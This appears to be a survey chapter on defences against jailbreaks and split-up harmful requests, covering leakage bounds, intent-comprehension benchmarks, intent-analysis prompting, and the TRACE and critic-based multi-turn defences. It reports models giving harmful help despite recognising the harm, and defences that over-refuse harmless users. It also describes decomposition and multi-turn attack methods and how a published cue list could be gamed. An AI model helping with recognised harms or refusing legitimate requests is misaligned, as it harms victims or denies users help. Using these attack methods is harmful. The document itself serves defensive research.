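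Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge and that safety filters would block if someone asked them directly. A small model acted as the adversary and could send up to six questions to a larger model behind filters. In the paper's first version, average leakage on biology questions was 0.95 when the adversary split each question up, against 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. On chemistry questions the figures were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, but it shows that an adversary can learn something from answers that all pass the filters.

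A defence against this must limit total leakage. Glukhov and colleagues define a censorship mechanism as a process between the model and the user that can replace the model's answers. It must keep the expected leakage below a limit for any questions the adversary chooses and any starting beliefs within a range the provider specifies.

Such a mechanism may have to treat each question separately, because the adversary can ask the questions in unconnected conversations. If it limits the leakage from each answer to ε, the total leakage over k questions is at most kε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. This term is zero when the answers are independent once the correct answer is fixed. In that case, six questions with a limit of 0.1 each can leak at most 0.6.

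The extra term can also account for the whole leak. Suppose the adversary wants a yes-or-no answer. One reply gives the result of a coin toss, and another reveals only whether the coin matches the correct answer. Each reply alone reveals nothing about the answer, so ε could be zero, but the two together reveal it completely. Limiting what each reply leaks does not limit the total leak unless the provider also knows how the replies combine.

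### What the limit costs harmless users

The simplest mechanism in the paper passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns something empty. To stay within ε, the provider sets t to ε divided by the largest expected leakage any single question could cause, or to 1 if that ratio exceeds 1.

Suppose the provider wants to leak at most 0.6 in total over six independent answers, and the worst question would leak 2. The limit per question is 0.1, so t, the probability of giving a real answer, is 0.1/2, or 5%. If empty replies are worthless, then by the first utility theorem the expected usefulness of an answer also falls to 5% of what it would otherwise be. Everyone subject to the mechanism would get a real answer only once in twenty tries on average, whatever their purpose.

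The protection is also weaker than it may sound, because the limit applies to the average. An adversary who asks six questions still has a 26% chance of getting at least one uncensored answer. Glukhov and colleagues tested attacks on ordinary filters, not on this mechanism. The mechanism mainly shows that a guarantee is possible and how much usefulness can be lost in providing it.

A cleverer mechanism might waste fewer answers, but the second utility theorem limits all of them. It measures usefulness by how much a harmless user learns about their own question from a reply. For any harmful question the provider wants to protect, that amount is at most the sum of:

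- the permitted leakage, ε;
- whatever the user would still not know about their own question after learning the harmful answer;
- whatever the reply does to make the adversary more confident in permitted answers, including wrong ones.

The limit comes from the harmful question and adversary that give the smallest sum. If a harmless user needs exactly the fact that the adversary wants, the second amount is zero, and the user can learn little more than ε unless the reply also pushes the adversary towards a permitted answer. If the user's question and the harmful question have nothing in common, the second amount equals all the information the user wanted, so that harmful question sets no real limit.

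The unavoidable loss of usefulness therefore occurs in dual-use requests. The theorem sets only an upper limit on usefulness, so researchers have to measure how often a real safeguard refuses harmless users. The theorem also applies only to information, so it doesn't cover the supplier fraud, where the employee already knows everything necessary and wants the assistant to act.

The theorem does not account for a user's purpose. The mechanism cannot distinguish a security tester from an attacker who wants the same fact, so both face the same limit. A provider that could verify the tester's authorization could set a looser limit, but proof of authorization would have to come from outside the conversation.

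## Do models miss the user's purpose, and does stating it first help?

Tests that measure understanding and behaviour separately suggest that weaker models mostly fail to identify the harm in a request, while stronger ones more often identify it but help anyway. Several groups have tried to fix both problems by making a system state the user's purpose before it answers or makes a judgement.

### Testing understanding and behaviour separately

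Wang and colleagues found that concrete detail makes models refuse less. Their test set, RiskCueBench, contains 120 harmful intents and 40 controls. They wrote each harmful intent in four ways, with or without concrete detail and with or without words that openly signal risk. With the controls, this made 640 prompts, all of them too abstract to call for usable instructions.

Each of 25 models received every prompt twice. The first time, the model had to fill in a form stating the requested action, its object, the goal, the context and the format. Its answers were scored from 0 to 4 on how well they matched the intended meaning, and a score of 3 or more counted as understanding the prompt. The second time, the model received the prompt as an ordinary request.

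This gave 3,000 pairs of a plain and a detailed version of the same harmful request. In the 2,335 pairs where the model understood both versions, adding detail lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points and a safety score by 0.440 on a scale from 0 to 4. It also made harmful help more common by 10.7 percentage points, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Across all 3,000 pairs, the refusal rate fell slightly less, by 16.4 percentage points. This suggests that misunderstanding did not cause the effect, because leaving out the misunderstood pairs would then have shrunk it.

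The drop in refusals is more reliable than the drop in the safety score. People who checked 400 of the records agreed with the final refusal label in 77% of cases, but with the exact safety score in only 40%.

A stricter definition of understanding also weakens the result. In the 766 pairs where the model got full marks on both forms, the refusal rate fell by only 0.064, and the statistical tests were inconclusive. Some apparent failures to act may therefore be cases of partial understanding. Filling in the form may also lead a model to work out a purpose it would not have considered while answering, so a correct form does not establish that the model recognized the purpose when it answered.

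### How much is not seeing, and how much is not acting?

The most direct measurements come from a study of assistants for devices such as smart glasses. In *Safety for Whom? Benchmarking Understanding Beyond Refusal in Egocentric Multimodal Assistants*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,902 harmful requests, each with a short video from the user's point of view. They asked nine models what the user wanted to do, whether that could cause harm, and if so to whom and how. GPT-4.1 compared the replies with reference answers. A request counted as understood if the model named the right action and scored at least 3 out of 5 for its account of the harm. The researchers separately recorded whether the model withheld harmful help when it received the request in the normal way.

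| Model | Understood, refused | Not understood, refused | Understood, helped | Not understood, helped | Share of harmful help given despite understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 11.2% | 9.9% | 6.0% | 62% |
| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 35.1% | 7.2% | 35.6% | 22.1% | 62% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 15.5% | 7.2% | 35.6% | 41.7% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% | 43% |
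| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 16.8% | 15.8% | 23.5% | 43.9% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0% | 15.6% | 17.7% | 36.7% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 7.2% | 6.2% | 24.0% | 62.6% | 28% |
| Baichuan 1.5 | 7.1% | 26.7% | 12.8% | 53.4% | 19% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 64.5% | 13% |

Gemini-3-flash-preview understood 70.7% of the requests and helped with half of those. When asked about secretly recording someone, it correctly described the privacy harm but also suggested places to hide the camera. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 understood more requests and refused far more often, but when it helped, it too had usually understood the harm.

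Across the nine models, about 35% of the harmful help came after the model had shown that it understood the request, and the other 65% did not. These proportions are almost reversed for the two closed models at the top of the table. The other seven are open models, mostly small, so better understanding would probably help them most. But understanding alone would not be enough, since the nine models refused only 50.2% of the requests they understood, compared with 24.4% of the rest.

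Whether models refuse to further a harm they recognize also depends on the subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that open-weight models correctly identified the harm but still gave guidance that would further it 4% of the time for human trafficking and 79% of the time for surveillance. Training may have covered trafficking more thoroughly, or models may treat surveillance as ordinary work for organizations.

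Models' internal activations also provide some evidence. *SafeDepth* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read these activations. By the 16th layer, a probe could separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.946. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the activations at layer 20 already pointed to danger, but the model still produced a harmful answer. The information was therefore present, but the model may not have been using it at that point, since a probe can find a pattern that plays little part in the answer.

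Models can also understand a change in context but fail to act on it, even when no one is trying to deceive them. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tested eleven models by giving them an update that changed the situation. Ten understood the update every time, but in most of the failures, the model stuck with the action that had seemed safe before.

### Can researchers measure comprehension without a safety test?

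*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) proposes a more general measure. A model that understands what people want should give similar answers to different wordings of one request and different answers to different requests. The paper therefore divides the variation in a model's answers into the parts due to the user's intent, the parts due to phrasing, and the remainder that occurs even when the prompt stays the same.

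Suppose a model estimates the length of two journeys, and each question is worded in two ways. Its average answers are 9 and 11 hours for the first journey and 19 and 21 for the second. The averages for the two journeys are 10 and 20, which gives a variance of 25. Wording adds a variance of 1, because the average for each wording is one hour from the average for its journey. If repeated answers to the same prompt add another 4, the total is 30. Intent (which journey the question is about) then accounts for 83% of the variation, wording for 3% and differences between repeated answers for 13%.

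Kunievsky and Evans used 24 estimation questions on subjects such as transport and personal finance. They changed the intent by changing a value in the question and varied the wording by translating each prompt through several languages and back into English. Intent explained about 20% of the variation for the two smallest of five models and about 50% for the three larger ones. The larger models also reacted more to phrasing.

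We can learn little about hidden purposes from these results, because the framework defines intent as the answer the user wants from the model. An honest clerk and a fraudster who both want a supplier's details corrected therefore have the same intent, and a model passes the test if it treats them identically. The framework can test whether irrelevant wording sways a model, which is relevant to RiskCueBench's finding about detail, but not whether the model detects what someone plans to do with the result.

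### Asking a model to state the purpose first

The simplest remedy is a prompt. In *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) first asked the model to identify the essential intention behind a user's message, with attention to safety, ethics and law. They then asked it to answer with that intention in mind while following its safety policy.

Across eight models, the method lowered the average attack success rate by 48.2 percentage points. For Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, the rate fell from 79% to under 3%. The experiments also gave early evidence that models can recognize harmful intent and still answer unsafely. On one set of disguised requests, most models could name more than 90% of the harmful intentions when asked, but without the method they gave safe answers to only about 30%.

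It is less clear that the stated intention caused the benefit. Zhang and colleagues replaced the intentions with a meaningless placeholder, and in another test with random tokens. The attack success rate rose somewhat but stayed below 10%, even when none of the intentions was correct. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting the model before it follows a manipulative prompt and reminding it of its policy. However, a reminder alone was much less effective on some models, leaving Vicuna-7B with an attack success rate of 48%.

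The method lowered some models' win rates in a comparison of answers to ordinary requests. Llama3-8B's fell from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek-67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%, while most of the others changed by no more than four points. An attacker can also interfere with the analysis, because the model reads the instruction to analyse and the user's message together. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) found that a one-stage version performed poorly against complex prompts that override earlier instructions or impose a role.

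*SIA* (Na, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that handle images and text. The model first describes the image, then uses five worked examples to help infer the user's intent from the description and the question, and finally answers. The paper tests this method on SIUO, a benchmark in which the image and the question are each harmless and only their combination calls for an unsafe answer.

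For Gemma3-4B, the share of safe answers on SIUO rose from 28.14% to 62.28% with both an image description and a statement of intent. The image description alone raised it to 48.50%. About 60% of the gain therefore came from the description, which gave the model easier access to the evidence, and the rest came from the stated intent.

One of the five worked examples shows how this can go wrong. A user asks what some of the signs in a picture of a political rally say, and the example describes the question as an attempt to infer people's politics or incite criticism of them. Someone who is merely curious could ask the same thing. The main results include no over-refusal rate, so we can't tell how often the method makes a model suspicious of harmless questions.

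### Training a classifier to write the purpose down

Training can tie the stated purpose more closely to the decision. Yeo and Satapathy (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained the answering model to infer the intent of an instruction before responding. After this training, no attack they tested succeeded more than half the time, and the model refused fewer harmless requests that contained alarming words.

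In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier and looked more closely at what the stated purpose adds. They selected hard prompts from WildGuardMix, an existing collection of safe and harmful prompts, keeping those that an automatic classifier gave a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. Six university students annotated the prompts, each time writing one sentence about the purpose and rating the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to safe or harmful. The researchers asked them to describe the underlying goal and leave out any disguise. The dataset, AIMS, has 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

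Even people found these prompts difficult. The annotators' agreement on whether a prompt was safe or harmful had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their labels differed from the original ones for more than a quarter of the prompts.

The researchers compared four ways of using the data, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B.

With supervised training, the model learned to write the purpose and then the label. Its F1 averaged 0.750 on two validation sets, compared with 0.668 for a model trained on the same data to write only the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct), so it is low if either is low. This comparison is the clearest evidence that writing down the purpose helps.

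For preference training, the researchers had the supervised model propose several purposes for each prompt, then asked it for the label that followed from each. They trained it to prefer the human annotation over proposals that led to the wrong label. In another version, the rejected proposals led to the right label, but a judge model classified them as misdescribing the purpose.

For distillation, a larger model received each prompt with its correct label and wrote out reasoning that led to that label. A smaller model then learned to write similar reasoning followed by the label. Some versions also learned to state the user's purpose between the two, which gave better results for 9 of 12 pairs of larger and smaller models. The version in the table below is based on Gemma-3-12B and learned from purposes the annotators wrote.

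**Reinforcement learning.** Starting again from the untrained Llama model, they had it write some reasoning, a purpose and a label, with 16 attempts at each prompt. The reward was a product:

reward = format × label × length × purpose

The label factor is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, so an attempt with the wrong label scores 0 even if its description is perfect. The purpose factor is 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on how well the judge model rates the match between the stated purpose and the human one. An attempt with the right label, format and length but a partly accurate purpose scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

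| Classifier (F1) | WildGuardTest | XSTest | AEGIS 2.0 | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 0.762 | 0.904 | 0.800 | 0.516 | 0.761 | 0.749 |
| Supervised | 0.856 | 0.908 | 0.803 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.792 |
| Preference, wrong labels rejected | 0.856 | 0.884 | 0.824 | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.812 |
| Preference, wrong purposes rejected | 0.851 | 0.909 | 0.814 | 0.708 | 0.766 | 0.809 |
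| Distillation, human purposes (Gemma-3-12B) | 0.876 | 0.936 | 0.805 | 0.702 | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| Reinforcement, no purpose reward | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.833 | 0.685 | 0.798 | 0.818 |
| Reinforcement, with purpose reward | 0.863 | 0.958 | 0.808 | 0.743 | 0.809 | 0.836 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted only | 0.880 | 0.920 | 0.809 | 0.676 | 0.791 | 0.815 |

The model trained with the full reward had the highest average of any system compared, at 0.836. The best dedicated guard model reached 0.809. That is impressive for a small model trained on so few prompts, but rewarding an accurate purpose contributed only modestly to the gain, since the average without that reward was 0.818.

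The effect of the purpose reward also varied by benchmark. It helped most on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, and on ToxicChat, which comes from real conversations with a chatbot. On WildGuardTest, the benchmark with the most disguised requests, the score fell slightly. Stating the purpose accurately may therefore do more to prevent false alarms than to detect disguised requests.

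The gains from preference training are doubtful. The table shows the best of ten runs, which the researchers selected using validation data. The averages over all ten were 0.795 and 0.786, roughly the same as with supervised training alone. The selection may also have favoured models that do well on two of the five tests, because the validation data came from the same sources, ToxicChat and AEGIS 2.0.

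The best reinforcement-trained model took about 25 milliseconds per prompt, compared with about 5 for the supervised model, because it wrote nearly eleven times as many tokens.

### A stated purpose can repeat the cover story

Ferrao and colleagues also examined the supervised model's mistakes. On WildGuardTest, 69% were harmful prompts that the model had labelled safe. In many of these, the model's description of the user's purpose repeated the prompt's framing, such as fiction, education or historical research, and left out the harmful content that the framing was meant to hide.

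The opposite mistake also occurred when one user asked whether the chatbot was allowed to give instructions about illegal activities. The supervised model and the reinforcement-trained one described the purpose in almost the same words, but the first labelled the question harmful and the second labelled it safe. The supervised model's description was adequate, but its decision did not follow from it. Tests of chat models show the same gap between recognising the purpose and acting on it.

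Preference training was better at recognizing harmful requests behind cover stories, and reinforcement learning was better at correcting false alarms. At least one of the models trained with these methods gave the right label for about 70% of the supervised model's errors. This figure doesn't account for any new errors those models made. The errors that none of them corrected included dual-use requests, for which a binary label may be unsuitable. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) instead tests how well a model adjusts its answer to the user's intent.

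### Does this help when the task comes in steps?

Most of these tests use single prompts, so they are only indirect evidence about decomposition attacks. A disguised prompt still contains the harmful request, while no single step of the supplier fraud does. The AIMS annotators had to infer the purpose from the prompt alone, and by that standard the correct description of the second step is that the user wants to update a supplier's details. A classifier could write that and still let the fraud through. To help against such attacks, it would have to describe the purpose of all the requests together, which is closer to the aim of methods such as *TRACE*.

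The closest evidence comes from experiments in *SEAM*, where the harm depends on facts from different screens. In one task, an agent has to book a spa session for a client. One page gives the temperature of the hot tub, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water that hot. Nobody in these tasks intends harm, so the tasks test whether an agent connects the facts, not whether it detects a bad purpose.

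General-purpose models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the range was 1.1% to 22.0%. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, partly because they often left tasks unfinished. They completed 24% to 84% of the harmless versions, compared with more than 91% for the other general-purpose models.

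The agents had nearly always opened the page that contained the decisive fact. When models that reasoned first were shown all the relevant pages together and asked whether to proceed, their answer was to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. The same models still carried out 18% to 51% of the harms when acting as agents, and in most of those cases their answer when asked had been to stop. One DeepSeek model's reasoning mentioned the conflict in at least 81% of its harmful runs, but the model then confirmed the booking.

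The researchers also interrupted runs of another DeepSeek model just before the final confirmation and asked whether the action should go ahead. Harmful confirmations fell by only 5.3 percentage points without reasoning and 11.5 with it. The model's answer was to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the record on screen contained the fact about the person, compared with 2% to 14% when the fact had appeared in an email several screens earlier.

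The set-up may explain part of this difference. The agent kept its own written replies and the two previous screenshots, but it saw the text of the email only as an image. Unless the agent had written the fact down, that fact may no longer have been in its input when it was asked about the purpose. If so, the agent lacked the information, as in the pruned conversations in the first section, and asking about the purpose couldn't restore it.

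A general instruction at the start, to check each screen for anything that would make the action unsafe, worked better than the late question. It lowered harmful actions by about 22 points, with or without reasoning, and completion of harmless tasks by 3 to 5 points. The model with reasoning still carried out 28% of the harmful actions. Having the agent note important facts as it reads them might do more, but the experiments did not include this.

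## Can a model be trained to follow the course of a conversation before it answers?

In the *SEAM* experiments, asking an agent about the danger just before the last step helped little. Developers can instead train a model to assess the whole conversation before every answer. *TRACE*, released in August 2026 by Miah, Anika and colleagues at Texas A&M University and Amazon, takes this approach. (A different method with the same name trains on 400 pairs of answers to isolated requests.) Across seven kinds of multi-turn jailbreak, the training lowered the average attack success rate on a small Llama model from 74.9% to 14.5%. The model still answered harmless but alarming-sounding prompts about as often as before. However, most of the attacks led up to a request for something forbidden, and TRACE's own rules would probably allow many harmful tasks that are split into smaller requests.

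### What the model writes before each answer

TRACE's output has two parts. STATE is a written assessment of the trajectory up to and including the user's latest message, and ANSWER is the only part the user sees. STATE contains, in this order:

- any signs of manipulation, called cues, and the turns where they appear;
- a harmless and a hostile reading of the user's intent, each with an explanation and a plausibility score from 1 to 10;
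- a risk score from 1 to 5;
- an action (allow, caution or decline) with a justification.

There are eleven possible cues. Four involve social pressure or pretexts, such as claims of authority or urgency. Three concern the structure of the conversation: gradual escalation, task splitting, and approaching a forbidden subject through a related innocent one. The other four are presenting the request as fiction, presenting it as routine, exploiting the model's earlier refusals or concessions, and concealing the request in code or euphemisms.

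The two plausibility scores are independent, so both can be moderately high when the evidence is ambiguous, or low when there is little evidence. A single probability would hide this difference. The idea comes from a method that intelligence analysts use to avoid settling on the first explanation that fits. When a composer asked for a musical theme for an erotic film, TRACE scored the harmless reading 8 and the hostile one 3, and suggested a melody. STAIR, an earlier defence that also reasons before answering, refused because of the film's genre.

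The risk score determines the action:

| Risk score | State of the conversation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Allow |
| 2 | Sensitive subject, credible harmless purpose | Allow |
| 3 | Heading towards harm, but a helpful answer to the latest message would not be harmful | Caution: help in general terms |
| 4 | Disguised request that a helpful answer could meet only with harmful content | Decline |
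| 5 | Harmful intent is plain from the latest message or the whole conversation | Decline |

In one test, the user described a school project on the history of cleaning products and, over four turns, worked up to asking for an advertisement that would make such a product sound tasty to children. TRACE answered the first three requests. It scored the fourth 4 for the harmless reading, 7 for the hostile reading and 4 for risk, and declined it.

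TRACE assesses the conversation from scratch at each turn. The trajectory it reads contains the user's messages and its own answers, but not its earlier STATE blocks. If an application prunes an early message, no note about it remains.

### The training conversations

The researchers assembled 7,000 conversations. In 4,000 of them, an automated attacker pursued harmful goals from a list of 300, using one of five published methods. Another 2,400 were ordinary conversations on non-sensitive subjects. For the remaining 600, the researchers took prompts that sound alarming but deserve an answer, and had a model write up to three earlier turns for each. These 600 examples teach the model being trained that a conversation can move towards a sensitive subject for innocent reasons.

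Each conversation provides several training examples, one ending at each of the user's messages. The first examples from an attack are often labeled "allow" because nothing suspicious has happened yet. The 4,900 training conversations gave about 18,200 examples. The researchers kept 120 of the 300 harmful goals for the final tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the STATE blocks. Where the correct action in an attack was to decline, the researchers replaced the original answer with a refusal. As a check, two graduate students independently labelled 200 examples. For the choice of action, weighted kappa was 0.92 between the two students, and 0.81 and 0.82 between each student and Claude. People can therefore apply the rules consistently, but the check didn't test whether the rules lead to the right decisions.

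### How the rewards work

Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model to reproduce the STATE and ANSWER of 12,500 examples. In reinforcement learning, it then makes eight attempts at each of 5,700 examples and receives three rewards for each attempt.

The reward for the risk score has a weight of 0.3. A correct score gets 1, a score one point too high gets −0.2, a score one point too low gets −0.4, and any larger error gets −1. The researchers penalize underestimates more because they consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm.

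The reward for cues has a weight of 0.2. When the annotation contains at least one cue, the reward is:

(correct cues − 0.5 × (missed cues + invented cues)) / annotated cues

The reward cannot fall below −1. If the annotation has two cues and the model finds one, misses the other and invents a third, the reward is (1 − 0.5 × 2) / 2 = 0.

The third reward, with a weight of 0.5, is for consistent behaviour. A fifth of it depends on whether the stated action matches the model's own risk score. The rest depends on whether another small model, Qwen3-8B, judges that the answer suits the correct action. When the correct action is to allow, a refusal earns −1, the same as harmful content. When the correct action is to decline, the judge checks whether the answer refuses, whether it contains useful substance and how harmful it is. Each check gives a value between −1 and 1, and the reward is their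 average.

Suppose the true risk is 4 and the model makes three attempts, finding the right cues each time:

| Attempt | Risk reward | Cue reward | Consistency reward | Weighted total | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts 4 and refuses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +0.39 |
| Predicts 5 and refuses | −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
| Predicts 3 and gives a partial, informative but harmless answer | −0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | −0.43 |

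Training makes attempts with above-average totals more likely and the others less likely. The researchers subtract the average from each reward separately and argue that this preserves distinctions a single combined reward would lose. But their formula as printed gives the same result as subtracting the average from the weighted total, so subtracting separately probably explains none of the improvement.

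The risk reward also gives −0.2 for mistaking a 3 for a 4, which turns a cautious answer into an unnecessary refusal, but −0.4 for mistaking a 5 for a 4, which doesn't change the action. The consistency reward partly makes up for this because it depends on the action.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the judge's three checks with a single measure of harm and left the 600 sensitive but harmless conversations out of the second stage. The attack success rate on X-Teaming, an automated attack that plans several strategies for each goal, fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. But refusals on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, rose from 7.0% to 36.7%. Under the simpler reward, the model was rarely penalized for refusing. The researchers made both changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

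### How TRACE compares with earlier defences

The researchers compared TRACE with several defences for the same model, Llama-3.1-8B:

- X-Guard adds training on 20,000 multi-turn attack conversations and 10,000 ordinary examples.
- Red-Queen-Guard learns from 11,200 pairs of preferred and rejected answers in multi-turn attacks.
- The neural barrier function, an idea from control theory, converts the conversation into a list of numbers, learns a boundary between safe and unsafe regions, and filters turns that it predicts would cross the boundary.
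- STAIR trains the model to reason about safety before answering. Its 50,000 training examples are all single requests.

Of the four attacks in the table, Crescendo escalates gradually, ICON places a request inside an official-looking document, Foot-in-the-Door builds on small concessions, and AMA works through analogies. TRACE's training data included Crescendo and ICON but not the other two. Each attack had several tries at each of the 120 test goals.

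| Defence | Average success, seven attacks | Crescendo | ICON | Foot-in-the-Door | AMA | Harmless prompts answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 74.2% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 48.3% | 93.0% |
| Neural barrier function | 50.6% | 60.0% | 7.5% | 74.2% | 31.7% | 87.5% |
| X-Guard | 44.4% | 28.3% | 65.0% | 37.5% | 23.3% | 87.5% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.5% | 20.8% | 80.0% | 47.5% | 28.3% | 78.8% |
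| STAIR | 31.4% | 10.0% | 69.2% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 53.1% |
| TRACE, first stage only | 29.0% | 40.8% | 2.5% | 35.0% | 29.2% | 90.1% |
| TRACE, both stages | 14.5% | 14.2% | 1.7% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 93.3% |

TRACE had the lowest attack success rate on every attack except Crescendo, where STAIR did better. But its lead over STAIR comes almost entirely from the five attacks it had trained on, where TRACE averaged 12.5% and STAIR averaged 35.2%. On the two new attacks, TRACE averaged 19.6% and STAIR averaged 22.1%, and on AMA the difference was one goal out of 120.

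TRACE's training carried over to new attacks, since the undefended model's average on those two was 64.6%. But it didn't carry over much better than STAIR's, even though STAIR had never trained on a multi-turn attack. TRACE's clearer advantage is that it gave this protection without refusing many harmless prompts. It answered 93.0% of the PHTest prompts and 93.6% of the XSTest prompts in full, compared with 44.1% and 62.0% for STAIR.

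The same training also lowered the average attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%. It helped against single-message jailbreaks too, although an automated attacker with ten independent attempts still succeeded on 38.3% of goals against Llama and 16.7% against Qwen.

The researchers also estimate how much TRACE raises an attacker's effort per success. They divide the average effort per goal by the attack success rate and compare the result with that of the undefended model. The increase ranged from 3.1 times for AMA to 122 times for ICON. The ICON figure is uncertain because it is based on only two successful attacks, and a third would have lowered it to roughly 80.

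STATE added an average of 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 521 during attacks. STAIR's reasoning was longer, at 594 and 660 tokens. The user has to wait while the model writes STATE, even if the question is harmless. On tests of general ability, the model's score fell from 81.1% to 79.6% on a set of school mathematics problems and rose from 61.5% to 68.2% on a set of varied reasoning tasks.

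### Does following the conversation explain the improvement?

The researchers attribute TRACE's results to its reasoning about the trajectory. The experiments don't fully establish this, because the researchers didn't train a model on the same conversations and answers without STATE. X-Guard is the closest comparison, but it used different data and had no reinforcement stage. TRACE's assessment may help in the same way as the written purposes in the AIMS tests, but how much it contributes is unknown. The researchers also didn't remove the cues or one of the two readings to see which part of STATE matters.

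The assessments do change as attacks develop. The share of turns with at least one cue rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% at the seventh. The share of refusals also rose, to 76% at the seventh. Part of this increase may arise because, in some of the attacks, the conversation ends as soon as the attacker succeeds, so the later turns come disproportionately from cases in which TRACE had already resisted the attack.

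In harmless conversations, the model almost never found a cue. The researchers conclude that it responds to manipulation and not merely to sensitive subjects. But the ordinary conversations in their data avoid sensitive subjects, so they are a poor test of this conclusion. PHTest and XSTest cover sensitive subjects, but only in single prompts. The evaluation lacks a test with harmless users who approach a sensitive subject over several turns, as a nurse or a security tester might. The 600 conversations in the training data were meant to prepare the model for such users, and similar conversations could have been used to test it.

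The attackers adapted to TRACE's answers but did not target STATE. Anyone who knows the format and the list of cues could try to manipulate the assessment or choose an approach the list doesn't cover. The researchers acknowledge this risk, which is practical because they have published their code and data.

### What TRACE's rules mean for a split-up task

Task splitting is one of the eleven cues, and it appears in some of the training conversations. ActorAttack, for example, ends with a request to combine the earlier answers. The model can refuse that request because the combined answer would be forbidden, but the supplier fraud never includes a request for a forbidden answer.

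Suppose TRACE detects the changed bank details and identifies task splitting when the user asks for the payment form. Its instructions allow a risk score of 4 only if a helpful answer to the latest message would itself require harmful content. A completed payment form contains nothing harmful, so the score should be 3 unless the whole conversation leaves no real doubt about the user's intent. Some doubt will usually remain, because an honest clerk could send the same four requests.

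A score of 3 leads to caution, which the instructions describe as limited help that does not advance a possible harmful goal. Limited help makes sense for a question about a dangerous subject, because the model can explain the general idea and leave out the details, but it makes less sense for a form, which the assistant either fills in or doesn't.

The reward makes this worse. When the correct action is caution, any answer that is long enough and judged harmless gets full marks, even one that does everything the user asked. A flat refusal scores −1. Unless the judge treats the completed form as harmful because of the earlier messages, training would push the model towards filling it in. TRACE could then describe the fraud correctly in STATE and still help with it.

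A different rule for caution could address this, such as having the assistant hold back the payment until someone has confirmed the new bank details with the supplier. *TRACE* tests a chat model without tools, so it provides no evidence on whether training could teach an assistant such a rule.

### Choosing among guesses about intent

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, leave the answering model unchanged and guide it with two critics, which are small trained components on top of a language model. In the standard version, the answering model writes five guesses about what the user wants before each answer. The first critic scores each guess by how well the rest of the conversation is likely to go if the model acts on it, and the system picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. The model then writes five possible answers based on that guess, and the second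 critic guides the choice among them.

During training, a response earns one point if it is safe and another if it helps a harmless user. Helping a harmless user safely earns 2, refusing anyone earns 1, and giving an attacker harmful help earns 0. The critic learns to predict the total over the current and future turns, with later points counting slightly less. So a guess that seems fine now but tends to lead to a harmful answer three turns later should get a low score.

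Belaire and colleagues prove that this selection never lowers the expected critic score compared with picking one of the guesses at random. If two guesses score 1 and 0, the system picks the first with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%, so the expected score is about 0.73 instead of 0.5. The guarantee covers only the critic's scores, so if the critic overrates a bad guess, the system becomes more likely to pick it.

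The more robust version of the method also considers how much better each guess is than the worst of the five. It multiplies the ordinary score by 0.2 and subtracts 0.8 times this advantage. As printed, the formula can favour a worse guess. If the worst guess earns 1 and another earns 2 on the last turn of a conversation, the worst would score 0.2 and the better one would score 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. The measured results may still be sound, but the formula is a doubtful explanation of them.

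In Belaire and colleagues' experiments, a language model played users who started with vague questions and gradually worked towards their real one. Some of these users were harmless, so the experiments also provide evidence about legitimate multi-turn conversations, which the tests of TRACE do not. With Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the robust version resisted 62.5% to 69.0% of attacks on four data sets and helped 90% to 95% of harmless users on the three that included them.

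The critic also works with models that are available only through an interface. With GPT-5.4-mini writing all the text and the small Zephyr model serving as the critic, the results were:

| GPT-5.4-mini | Attacks resisted, medical | Harmless users helped, medical | Attacks resisted, general | Harmless users helped, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 45.9% | 99.0% | 48.3% | 98.0% |
| Medium reasoning | 50.0% | 99.4% | 50.8% | 97.9% |
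| No reasoning, with the robust critics | 75.5% | 96.2% | 71.3% | 98.5% |

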